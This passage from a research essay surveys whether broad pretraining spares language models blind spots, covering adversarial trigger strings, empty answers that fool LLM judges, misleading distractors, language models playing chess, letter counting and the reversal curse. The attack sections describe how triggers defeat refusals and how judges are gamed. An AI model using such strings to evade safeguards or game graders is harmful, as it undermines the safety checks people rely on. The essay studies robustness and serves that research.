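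Later work found less transfer. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested 13 open models and found that triggers transferred poorly and inconsistently. Resistance depended heavily on how developers had taught a model to refuse. Models trained on preferences between pairs of answers were extremely hard to attack, even with triggers made for them, while models that had only learned to imitate good answers were highly vulnerable. Pretraining alone therefore doesn't determine how well a model resists these strings.

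### Larger and newer models

Larger models are not reliably safe from these attacks. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion weights in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). Their team included Gleave and Tom Tseng, who had worked on the Go attacks. The team trained most of the models to classify text, then added a short string to each input, chosen separately for that input. Finding a string that works on one input is easier than finding one that works on all of them, so the team's success rates don't directly measure how well universal triggers work.

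On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, one Pythia model was easier to fool than another with less than a fiftieth as many weights. Size made no apparent difference when models had to say which of two words was longer. Results were also mixed for the Qwen2.5 family, which was trained on 18 trillion tokens, about 60 times as many as Pythia. Zhao and colleagues also found an uneven pattern among Qwen2.5 judges, with those of 7 to 14 billion weights accepting fewer empty answers than those of 32 or 72 billion.

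More recent models do well when the added text was not chosen to mislead them. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four standard tests. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any test.

The changes on individual questions were larger than this average. On the worst-affected tenth of questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, GPT-5.5 lost an average of 10 points after a correction for chance, GPT-5.4 lost 26, and Mistral Large 3 lost 47. Other questions became easier by similar amounts, so the changes largely cancelled out. The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.00 on this test. The made-up words were therefore not a universal trigger, and an attacker could not use one model's failures to predict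 another's.

Distractions that resemble useful information do more harm. *QMFOL* (2026) reports that adding 20 irrelevant rules reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on logic problems from 86% to 77%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less. A similar amount of plain filler made little difference, so the rules themselves caused the drop, not the extra length. Resistance to such distractions evidently depends on more than model size. In a test of open models, *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) found that some with 9 to 27 billion weights still scored 100% with 128 irrelevant rules, while a 14-billion-weight version of R1 fell to 65% with 64.

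False statements are even more effective. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) reports that focused misleading statements succeeded about 36% of the time against GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning, 40% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 65% against Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning. These models are far better at medicine than any 2019 classifier, so the results suggest that ability does not guarantee robustness. But a person without medical training might also believe an authoritative-sounding false statement, and writing one for each question takes more thought than pasting in a trigger.

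It is unclear how much models benefit from longer reasoning. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI's researchers inserted an attacker's text into arithmetic problems and told the model to ignore it. Howe and colleagues cite this work as evidence that more reasoning can reliably improve robustness. Zhang and colleagues also found that a little reasoning greatly reduced GPT-5.4's instability, but more reasoning did not eliminate it.

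Other tests found the opposite. In the medical test, more reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly harder to mislead but Gemini slightly easier. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distracting documents and conversations to a range of tasks and found that accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. Text written to resemble useful evidence reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score by 38.3%, compared with 9% for random documents. More reasoning may help a model identify irrelevant text, but may also give it more opportunities to use false evidence.

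### Are nonsense strings just missing data?

A defender of the argument from data can reply that human text leaves out nonsense strings, so models' failures on them support the claim that coverage matters. The weakness of R1's plain English triggers also fits this claim, since pretraining data contains plenty of stray facts and advice.

This is a reasonable defence of the explanation, but the prediction still fails. People chose broad pretraining data for its coverage, and attackers can still find strings outside it. Even a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 strings of ten tokens, so a model has to learn a general rule for ignoring irrelevant text, just as KataGo has to learn one for rings.

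Not all triggers are nonsense. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes a search designed to produce natural-looking triggers and reports that they were still effective. The word "Solution" must appear millions of times in any large collection of text. It is probably rare as a complete answer that someone then grades, so a defender of the data explanation could still call this a gap in the data. But if common words in a slightly unusual place count as a gap, broad pretraining offers much less protection than the prediction suggests.

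Missing data does not as easily explain why web-page fragments misled RoBERTa, because the fragments came from its training data. Broader data collection brought in the material that the triggers exploited, much as learning to read made CLIP vulnerable to written labels.

The defender's other reply is that developers add refusal after pretraining as a thin layer of behaviour, so a string that defeats it is weak evidence of what the model learned from human text. Meade and colleagues' results support this reply, because the type of later training made such a large difference. This is a good reason to give the refusal attacks little weight when judging the prediction.

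But triggers also damage ordinary tasks such as classifying reviews and marking mathematics. Later training may be partly responsible there too, but Zhang and colleagues found that the base models they tested already had the problem. In Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from throughout its training, sensitivity to irrelevant text grew during pretraining as the model became more capable, and later training made it worse. In another comparison, scores on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 24.5 points with the base version of Gemma 4 12B and by 40.7 with the finished version.

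### How the triggers compare with the cyclic attack

The cyclic attack and the language-model triggers differ greatly in strength and cost:

| | Cyclic attack on KataGo | Irrelevant sentences on R1 | Empty answers to judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits | At most doubled a 1.5% error rate | Accepted up to 95.1% of the time |
| Transfer | Weak until a person or program adapts it | Uneven, from V3 to R1 | Works on judges from several developers |
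| Discovery | More than 1,000 GPU-days | At most about 32,000 altered problems | By accident |
| Repair | Incomplete after years of seeding | Not tested | Nearly complete against the ten known responses |

Judged only by how much the attacks affected them, R1 was much more robust than KataGo. But the empty answers worked almost as reliably as the cyclic attack and were far easier to find and use. A single punctuation mark can make a judge model fail, whereas an attacker has to steer KataGo through more than a hundred moves. This counts heavily against the prediction if "fewer blind spots" means that failures are harder to find.

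The weakness to empty answers was also much easier to fix. Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 examples of marked answers and added 20,000 in which the response was only an opening sentence, marked "no". A judge based on Qwen2.5 7B and trained on this data accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average, down from 12.6% before training. None of the ten was among the added examples, so the training generalized fairly well. Most of the improvement probably came from ordinary practice at marking, because a judge trained on only the original 160,000 examples accepted 1.1%.

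The repaired judge's score covers only the ten known responses, while KataGo's seeded networks faced retrained adversaries. The judge's recovery looks better than KataGo's, but a fair comparison would need a new search for strings that fool the repaired judge.

Howe and colleagues came closer to that by repeatedly attacking their classifiers and training them on the results. Five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5%. The larger models also resisted fairly well when the researchers moved the string from the end of the text to a point nine-tenths of the way through. But no model reliably resisted a string at the beginning. KataGo was similarly vulnerable when an adversary moved the ring from a corner to the side of the board.

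Attackers still had the advantage at every model size that Howe and colleagues tested. When a defender doubled the compute spent on adversarial training, an attacker could keep the same success rate without doubling their own compute. This advantage shrank as the models grew, so it might disappear if the trend continued. However, the largest adversarially trained model had fewer than 12 billion weights, and the trend comes from classifiers facing a few known types of attack.

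## Language models playing chess

Chess is well represented in ordinary text, unlike the empty answers and made-up words that mislead language models. Written sources include millions of recorded games, as well as opening manuals, puzzles, annotated matches and explanations of the rules. A large language model has probably processed more chess than anyone could study in a lifetime. If broad pretraining protects a model from blind spots in the subjects it covers well, it should do so in chess.

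### Weak play and blind spots

A blind spot is different from general weakness. A beginner makes mistakes in all kinds of positions, whereas KataGo could beat the best professionals at Go and still misjudge a ring of stones. To show that a chess program has a blind spot, a test has to find a kind of position where the program does much worse than usual but a competent human does not.

Suppose two programs are tested on positions with a pinned piece, which cannot move without exposing its own king to capture. The error rates here are invented:

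| | Ordinary positions | Positions with a pinned piece |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 30% | 35% |
| Program B | 1% | 35% |

Programs A and B fail equally often when a piece is pinned, but only B has a blind spot, because B is otherwise strong. A would probably improve with pins as it got better at chess in general, while B would need to learn about pins specifically.

Illegal moves make language models hard to compare with engines. KataGo and the chess engine Stockfish never move illegally, because ordinary code lists the legal moves and the engine chooses among them. A language model writes its move as text, so it can produce an illegal one, such as moving a bishop through a pawn. An engine's perfect record is therefore due more to its programmers' code than to its network. A test would be fairer if it gave the language model the same list of legal moves or took the list away from the engine.

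### The models of 2025

In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 language models against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Each model played 30 games as Black. On its turn, it could request a diagram of the board, request a list of the legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it failed three times in a row to give a valid instruction or used up ten exchanges without moving.

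The table gives the average results for 15 reasoning models and 29 others:

| Result | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drew | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Lost by failing to give a valid instruction or move | 24.4% | 71.9% |

These averages leave out more than ten models that scored nothing. Most of the defeats came from failing to follow the procedure, so they are weak evidence of how the models judged positions. But models that followed the procedure often played badly too. Qwen2.5-Max drew 29 of its 30 games against an opponent that moved at random, and nearly all its games ran to the 100-move limit because it could not deliver checkmate.

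The quality of individual moves also suggests general weakness. GPT-4.1-mini reduced its winning chances by at least 30 percentage points on 31.3% of its moves. The reasoning model o4-mini did so on 4.2% of its moves with a medium amount of reasoning.

Kolasani and colleagues then matched the best models against a chess engine with adjustable strength and estimated their Elo ratings. In the Elo system, a player with rating R has this expected score against an opponent with rating S, counting a draw as half a point:

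expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

A player rated 200 points above the opponent should score about 76% of the available points. OpenAI's o3, with a low amount of reasoning, had a rating of about 758, slightly above that of the average player on Chess.com.

Small changes to the procedure sometimes made a large difference. The table shows the scores of two reasoning models against the random opponent:

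| Procedure | o4-mini (low) | Grok 3 Mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.3% | 61.7% |
| Board and legal moves supplied automatically | 96.7% | 71.7% |
| Board given in FEN | 95.0% | 63.3% |
| No list of legal moves | 86.7% | 36.7% |

With only 30 games in each row, chance could easily shift a score by ten points, so only the largest differences mean much. One of these is that o4-mini did far better with FEN than with a diagram. This is odd because FEN packs the whole board into a single line of letters and numbers, which most people would find much harder to read. The model's trouble with the diagram looks more like a blind spot than its ordinary blunders do, although it isn't really "otherwise strong", since it sometimes fails to beat an opponent that moves at random.

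Other tests from 2025 also found that models could know the rules and still play badly. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) ran more than 800 games with 13 language models. None could beat Maia-1100, an engine designed to play like a human amateur, and a few did worse than a random player. Most could not play effectively without a list of legal moves, and several made illegal moves even with one.

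Reasoning models such as o3 answered almost perfectly when Liu and colleagues asked them which piece stood on a given square and where it could move, so the models' main difficulty was choosing good moves. The chess transformer that Mészáros and colleagues tested on strange positions had a similar problem.

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) is broader, with 3,500 questions in five categories. The easiest category tests the rules, for example by having models list all the legal moves of one piece or give the exact position after a sequence of up to 15 moves. In the harder categories, models must recognise tactical patterns, solve short puzzles, estimate which side is ahead and pick the best comment on a position. Wen and colleagues found persistent weaknesses in all five categories, as one would expect from models that are weak at chess in general.

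Even the best models made beginners' mistakes. In August 2025 o3 beat Grok 4 in the final of an exhibition tournament on Kaggle Game Arena, a site where language models compete at games. In one game between them, given in The Spectator's *LLM chess*, o3 left its queen open to capture on move 12, and Grok 4 lost its queen four moves later to a simple fork, an attack on two pieces at once. The columnist observed that such games often begin sensibly, presumably because the models are repeating known openings, and go wrong later.

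### How models play in late 2026

These results are now badly out of date. By February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Game Arena chess rankings, and Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reported a significant improvement over the previous Gemini generation. Newer models are stronger again. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a live leaderboard, estimates ratings from game results, using several engines with fixed ratings as reference points. These are some of its ratings from mid-November 2026:

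| Player | Rating | Games | Moves legal at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium reasoning | 2243 | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 1996 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high reasoning | 1867 | 11 | 98.2% |
| Maia-1100 | 1628 | 537 | 100% |
| Random mover | 400 | 2,003 | 100% |

The ratings based on 11 or 13 games could be off by 200 points, but language models have clearly improved. About 20 versions now rank above Maia-1100, which no model could beat in ChessArena. By the leaderboard's conversion, Gemini 4 Carbon would have an international rating of about 2130, the level of a very strong club player.

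The best models therefore play well enough to make it reasonable to ask about blind spots, and their illegal moves are the obvious place to look. If a game lasts 40 moves and each attempt is independent, Gemini 4 Carbon would try at least one illegal move in about 8% of games, GPT-6 Astra in 18% and Claude Fable 5.2 in 52%. A human of similar strength who could see the board would do so much less often. However, some of these attempts may be mistakes in writing down a legal move rather than evidence that the model misread the position.

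Ratings also vary with the test. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports ratings for several models that each played 32 games against engines. It rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, close to the leaderboard's 2178, but *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) reported another ranking in April that put the model at 1869. The paper rates GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, while the leaderboard rates it at only 1587 with the same high reasoning setting.

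Chance probably does not explain all of that last gap, since the leaderboard's 95% range for the model ends at 1758. The two tests use different rating scales, but this made little difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol may be sensitive to how a test presents the game, as o4-mini was.

Results on chess puzzles suggest a similar level of current strength. For *Chess Puzzles* (2025), the research group Epoch AI generated 100 new positions, each with a single best move. Every game began with six random moves by each side, so the positions should be unfamiliar. Stockfish then continued the game at reduced strength, and Epoch AI selected positions in which Stockfish missed the best move. Epoch AI discarded puzzles with obvious answers, such as capturing an undefended piece.

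In December 2025, every frontier model solved less than 40% of the puzzles. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 64%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Epoch AI also gave about 20 of the puzzles to each of five human players, most of them rated between 1700 and 2400. They scored between 40% and 75%, and 58% overall. Their puzzles were slightly harder than the full set, and the average model scored 5.4 points lower on them. If GPT-5.6 Sol's score dropped by the same amount, it would be about 59%, close to the humans' 58%.

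This is good evidence that language models can now handle unfamiliar chess positions about as well as strong club players. It doesn't show whether their errors are concentrated in particular kinds of position. Two models could both score 64% even if one failed occasionally on every kind of puzzle and the other failed every puzzle that needs a quiet defensive move.

### How much of this comes from pretraining?

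Reasoning accounts for much of the improvement. The leaderboard rates GPT-5.1 at 1430 with high reasoning and 487 without any, barely better than the random mover. GPT-5.5 without reasoning rates only 103. The pretrained knowledge is presumably the same with or without reasoning, so a model that has read a lot about chess can still play terribly when it doesn't reason before moving.

Pretraining matters, because a model that had never read about chess would have no rules to reason with. But the prediction is that broad pretraining itself should prevent blind spots, and a current model's strength at chess is weak evidence for that. Developers may have also trained some models on chess problems, and later training of any kind could have taught them to check their moves.

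One old model is a striking exception. OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct in September 2023. It does not use a separate reasoning stage, but the leaderboard still ranks it first among models of that kind:

| Model | Rating | Games | Moves legal at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 204 | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −500 | 299 | 47.8% |

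GPT-3.5-turbo, the chat model from the same family, tried an illegal move more than half the time. The instruct model may do even better in other tests. A Hacker News commenter reported that about 5 of its 8,205 moves were illegal, though a forum comment is weak evidence.

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct probably plays chess as well as it does because it continues a text instead of holding a conversation. When the text is a list of a game's moves in standard chess notation, the natural continuation is another sensible move. Liu and colleagues mention an early finding that a GPT-3.5 model could play chess in this format, and say that later analysis showed it was relying on memorised patterns. If so, those patterns were enough for it to play at about the level of Maia-1100.

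This suggests that a model can learn a lot of chess from pretraining but fail to use it when a question comes in an unfamiliar format. Training on more chess games would not necessarily help, because the model is missing the connection between the games and the question. However, OpenAI's models also differ in their training data and later training, so this comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from the format.

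### Networks that learn from a chess engine

Google DeepMind reached a much higher level in 2024 with a transformer trained only on chess. The model had 270 million weights and learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations of moves, without running a search of its own. Its rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess is grandmaster level. Liu and colleagues point out that it is a specialised network and not a general language model, so its strength is not evidence about the benefits of broad pretraining.

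The network's known gaps still help separate the causes of blind spots. It sees only the current position, so it cannot tell when a move would repeat an earlier position and allow the opponent to claim a draw. It may also switch plans from turn to turn when it is winning easily, because if five moves all have a 99% chance of winning, it has little basis for choosing the one that leads to checkmate soonest. DeepMind's researchers got around this by letting Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

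Aimless play in a won position fits the definition of a blind spot fairly well, since a beginner can deliver a simple checkmate. But the model's inputs leave out the history of the game, and its training target barely rewards finishing quickly. Neither problem comes from a shortage of examples, so more varied games would not fix them.

Queen, the model that Bhaskar and colleagues built at Princeton, combines a chess network with a language model. The chess network comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by self-play. The language model is SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights and little or no special training in chess. New layers between them let the language model draw on Leela's internal calculations as it writes. Training had three stages:

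1. The new layers learned to read Leela's calculations by answering questions about positions, first about where the pieces stood and later about which captures or checks would be possible after several more moves. Leela and the language model stayed frozen.
2. The model learned the format of an explanation from about 8,600 examples by GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had a recommended move, the likely continuation and the reasons in words.
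3. The model proposed three moves in a position and explained the position after each one. Another language model combined these into a better explanation of the original position, and Queen trained on the result if Stockfish judged its main line to be an improvement. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated this stage seven times.

The last stage raised Queen's rating from 1782 to 2697, just below the Lichess rating of a typical grandmaster. Queen also recommended an acceptable move in 97.1% of 1,000 positions from human games, compared with 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A move counted as acceptable if it lowered the expected win rate by less than 10 percentage points.

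Most of this strength comes from Leela. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), the paper rates the Leela network alone at 2987, so Queen loses 290 points by turning Leela's judgement into words. The 514 in the headline is the rating of a separate version that Bhaskar and colleagues trained without Leela, not of the finished Queen with Leela removed. They gave this version the positions as lists of pieces and compared it with the 1782-rated model from the end of the second stage.

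The figure of 514 is also less exact than it looks. The version without Leela lost all 32 games, and no finite Elo rating fits a player who always loses, because a lower rating always fits the results a little better. Another model that lost all its games received exactly the same rating, so 514 is probably just the lowest value that the calculation allows. The puzzle results are more informative:

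| Version at the end of the second stage | Rating | Acceptable first moves on tactical puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Without Leela | 514 | 9.7% |
| With Leela, but without the questions about positions | 514 | 1.3% |

The version in the last row had a near-superhuman chess network attached to it and still could not play, because it had never learned to interpret the network's calculations. A milder form of this problem appeared in small models trained only on game records, some of which could output the board position accurately but did not choose more robust moves.

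General language training seems to have contributed very little to Queen's play. Bhaskar and colleagues got better early results when they replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations with simple templates based on Stockfish's analysis. After the same number of rounds, the template version was rated 2497 and the standard version 2346. But SmolLM3 is tiny by current standards, so these results do not show that a frontier model's broad knowledge would be equally unhelpful.

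Queen's explanations are weaker than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a judge, scored them 2.76 out of 5 for correct use of ideas such as forks and pins, and scored its own explanations 3.61. Queen sometimes describes a pattern that is not on the board, and the third stage can pass such mistakes on to the next version. A grandmaster would rarely recommend the right move and then point to a fork that doesn't exist. These mistakes are a plausible blind spot, but one judge's average score does not show how often they happen or in what kinds of position.

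The third stage is also relevant to the missing-adversary explanation because, unlike ordinary self-play, it was designed to find Queen's mistakes. Some of its positions came from games between Queen and Stockfish, and Bhaskar and colleagues kept every position in which Queen had made a mistake but only an eighth of the others. When Queen misjudged one of its three proposed moves, the program played that move and repeated the process from the resulting position. But the training positions came from human games, puzzles and games against Stockfish, where neither side was trying to reach positions that Queen would misjudge.

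### Consistency checks on Leela

Queen could also inherit mistakes from Leela. Testing a superhuman engine is difficult because no human knows the right evaluation in a hard position, but a tester can check whether the engine's evaluations are consistent. For example, if the tester swaps the colours and turns the board around, the player to move should have the same chances as before.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied checks like this to Leela. Leela was usually consistent, but in rare cases it evaluated a player as winning in one position and losing in an equivalent one. More search reduced the number of failures without eliminating them.

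When Leela evaluates two equivalent positions very differently, at least one evaluation must be badly wrong, and a competent human would see that the positions are equivalent. So Leela does make errors, as one might expect of an engine trained by self-play, but they are much less serious than KataGo's. They are scattered and rare, and an opponent would need to know how to steer a game towards them. Nobody has shown that they occur in a particular kind of position on which Leela consistently fails.

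The same method works for language models. Lichess describes a study that transforms positions while preserving the relations between the pieces, then checks whether a language model's evaluation stays the same. The positions come from random moves, so the models cannot rely on ones they have already seen. The study also includes impossible positions, and a model passes these tests only if it recognises that the positions break the rules. An engine might evaluate such a position anyway, so broad knowledge of chess could give language models an advantage here.

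In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, Queen chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time, so it does not simply copy Leela. That makes it less likely to inherit every error, but in these positions the two could differ without either being wrong. A better test would check whether Queen also misjudges positions that Leela misjudges.

### Which failures count?

The blunders language models made in 2025 provide little evidence for or against this explanation, because those models were weak at chess in general and later models make far fewer of them. The blunders are evidence against the simpler idea that a model will be good at any subject its training data covers well.

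The illegal moves of the strongest current models are better candidates for blind spots. A player rated around 2000 knows how the pieces move, and these models can explain the rules. But they fail on only one move in 200. These failures would amount to a blind spot only if most of them came from a few kinds of situation, such as pinned pieces or positions in check, and the model kept failing when it saw those situations again.

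Researchers could collect the positions in which a model tried an illegal move and present each one 50 times, then do the same with a copy that has one small change, such as moving the enemy piece responsible for a pin. If the model usually failed on the original and succeeded on the copy, the pin would be the cause, just as breaking the ring showed that it had caused KataGo's error. If the model failed only once in 50 attempts on each version, the mistake would be closer to a random error.

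A more direct test of the prediction would give language models chess positions that self-play engines misjudge. AlphaZero solved under 4% of the Penrose puzzles after ordinary self-play. Some of these puzzles involve fortresses, which chess books explain in words, so a language model might recognise a fortress even though it is a much weaker player than AlphaZero. That would be evidence that broad pretraining removes a blind spot that self-play leaves. The puzzles would have to be new, since the published ones and their answers may be in the training data.

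A fair comparison with KataGo would also need an adversary trained against a language model that plays strong chess, and nobody seems to have published an attempt to train one. Cost is one obstacle. At the leaderboard's prices, 100,000 games against Gemini 4 Carbon with medium reasoning would cost about $35,000. Bhaskar and colleagues often paid more than $15 for a single game against GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning, and at that price 100,000 games would cost at least $1.5 million. Queen is small, so training an adversary against it would cost less, but a weakness in Queen could come from Leela's self-play, the language model or the layers that connect them.

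## Errors from tokens, image encoders and habits learned from human data

It is hard to tell whether a strong model's illegal chess moves are random slips or signs of a blind spot. Researchers understand the causes of some other failures much better. In several, the model doesn't receive the information it needs or stores it in a form it can't easily use, so more varied text would not obviously help. In others, broad data itself causes the error.

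### Letters inside tokens

A tokenizer might split "strawberry" into the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", and the language model receives a number for each. These numbers contain no information about the letters in each token. To count the r's, the model must have learned how each token is spelled from other text, such as spelling lists and word games.

That knowledge would be enough. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that letter counts simply add up across tokens:

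r's in "strawberry" = r's in "str" + r's in "aw" + r's in "berry" = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3

Tokens make counting letters harder to learn but not impossible, because a vocabulary is finite and a model could in principle store the letter counts for every token and add them.

Many models have not learned to answer questions about the letters in words reliably. The models in *CharBench* (2025) averaged 50.3% on such questions. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), several small open models did little better at counting letters than the 33% expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave the same answer, usually 1, which is a decent guess for most letters in most words.

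Tokens probably explain only part of the problem. *CharBench* found that accuracy depended more on how often the letter occurred than on how the tokenizer had split the word. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) also notes that models without a tokenizer still struggle with tasks like these.

Changing how text is split into tokens does help, though. *StochasTok* (Sims and Foster, 2025) randomly splits tokens into smaller ones during training, so "berry" might become "ber" and "ry". This made models substantially better at counting letters and at other word games, and it also worked on models that had already finished pretraining. The method makes the training data more varied only in how words are split, although one could still call that broader data.

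Reasoning models have a simpler solution, which is to write the word out one letter at a time. Hou and colleagues gave models a log of keystrokes and asked for the text that the typist ended up with:

| Model | Reasoning | Text exactly right | Average tokens on keystroke tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 0% | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 94% | 2,102 |
| GPT-4 | No | 0% | 22 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 100% | 1,011 |

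The DeepSeek comparison is more useful because R1 and V3 share the same pretrained base. The difference between their results comes from later training and longer answers, not broader pretraining. The improvement also depends on how much the model reasons. When Hou and colleagues reduced o4-mini's reasoning from high to low, its score for repairing text with disguised letters fell from 47% to 20%.

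Any literate person can count the letters in a word, so letter counting fits the definition of a blind spot for a model that answers immediately. But a person who saw only the code numbers the model receives would struggle too. KataGo, by contrast, receives the whole board and still misjudges the ring.

### Tokens that training barely touched

Some tokens cause much stranger behaviour. Developers usually build a vocabulary from strings that are common in one collection of text, but the model may later train on different text. A username that appears often on one web forum can get its own token and then hardly appear in the training text.

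The network stores a list of numbers for each token. The lists start out random, and training shapes each one mainly through the passages that contain its token. If a token almost never appears in the training data, its list stays close to meaningless, but the rest of the network still uses it as input. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described in 2023. When users asked GPT-3 models to repeat it, the models often gave an unrelated word or an evasive reply.

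This failure fits the argument from data better than almost any other because its cause is a lack of examples. It also weakens the case for breadth, since a wider collection of text brings in more odd strings that might get tokens. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) presents an automatic method for finding these tokens, which developers can then remove or train on. KataGo's developers, by contrast, have no list of the rings it misjudges.

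### Facts learned in one direction

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer "Who was the first woman in space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often cannot make this inference.

They invented celebrities, so that no model could already know the answers, and trained GPT-3 on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One group of 30 facts always put the name first and another always put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The researchers then asked about the facts in both directions:

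| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a question was reversed, the models gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues tried larger models, more facts, and training that included other facts in both orders, but none of this helped. The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the problem was in how they had stored what they learned.

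Next-token prediction may explain this, because the sentence about Barrington trains the model to produce the film after the name but never the name after the film.

GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what data GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals. However, Llama models without such avoidance training had the same gap.

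Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that even training on the entire internet would not solve this problem, because many facts would still appear in only one order. This follows from Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few things come up constantly and most very rarely. Suppose writers put the name first 90% of the time. A fact with 100 independent mentions will almost certainly appear in both orders, but a fact with two has an 82% chance of appearing in only one. More text adds mentions of old facts, but it also adds new facts with only one or two mentions.

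Changes to the training method work better. Golovneva and colleagues trained on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got far better results on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80% on a task where Llama scored 0%. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a special mix of training data to raise a small model's success rate from near zero to 50%.

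These repairs may be shallower than they look. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models that had learned to answer in both directions and found little sign of a single stored fact. The models seemed to store the fact separately for each direction. This is a bit like the Go engine that went through nine rounds of attacks and apparently learned a correction for each shape instead of a general rule about rings.

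The gap is now much smaller in practice. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Of the facts GPT-5 could complete in their original context, it recalled 82.9% when the question followed the article's order and 74% when it reversed that order. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. Part of the improvement since 2023 may come from a change in the test, because many Wikipedia facts also appear elsewhere in the opposite order, while Berglund and colleagues' invented facts did not.

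Calderon and colleagues also found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the models chose from a list of answers. So the models had stored the connection but could not always retrieve it. People have the same trouble with a name on the tip of the tongue, so the remaining gap looks more like ordinary forgetting than a blind spot.

### Different pictures with nearly the same code

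Many models that answer questions about pictures rely on an image encoder, a network that turns each picture into numbers for the language model. CLIP, a common choice in early systems, learned from captions, so its training did little to make it record details that captions leave out. For example, "a dog on the grass" describes a dog facing left as well as one facing right. If the encoder turns both pictures into nearly the same numbers, the language model can barely tell them apart, however well it reasons.

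Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched for pairs of pictures with this problem. They measured how alike two codes *a* and *b* are by the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two image codes is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Tong and colleagues collected pairs of existing images that scored above 0.95 with CLIP but below 0.6 with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. For each of 150 pairs, they wrote a simple question about the visible difference, such as which way the dog is facing.

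A model got credit only if it was right about both pictures, so guessing between two options would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. GPT-4V and Gemini were the only models to score above 25%, and GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people.

A model that can't tell the two pictures in a pair apart should score below chance, because it will tend to give the same answer for both. If it does this for every pair, it gets one picture right and the other wrong each time, and scores zero.

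Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine kinds and tested ten versions of CLIP and similar encoders on 15 pairs of each kind. Bigger networks and datasets helped with colour and the state of an object, but not reliably with the other seven kinds. No encoder, not even one with 5 billion weights, got more than 26.7% of the orientation pairs right. CLIP handles unfamiliar styles of image well because its data is varied, but adding more captioned images doesn't help much with details that the captions rarely mention.

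Adding DINOv2's codes to CLIP's made a model better at these questions, which suggests that the training objective was at fault. Averaging the two sets of codes made the model worse at following instructions, but alternating between them avoided this.

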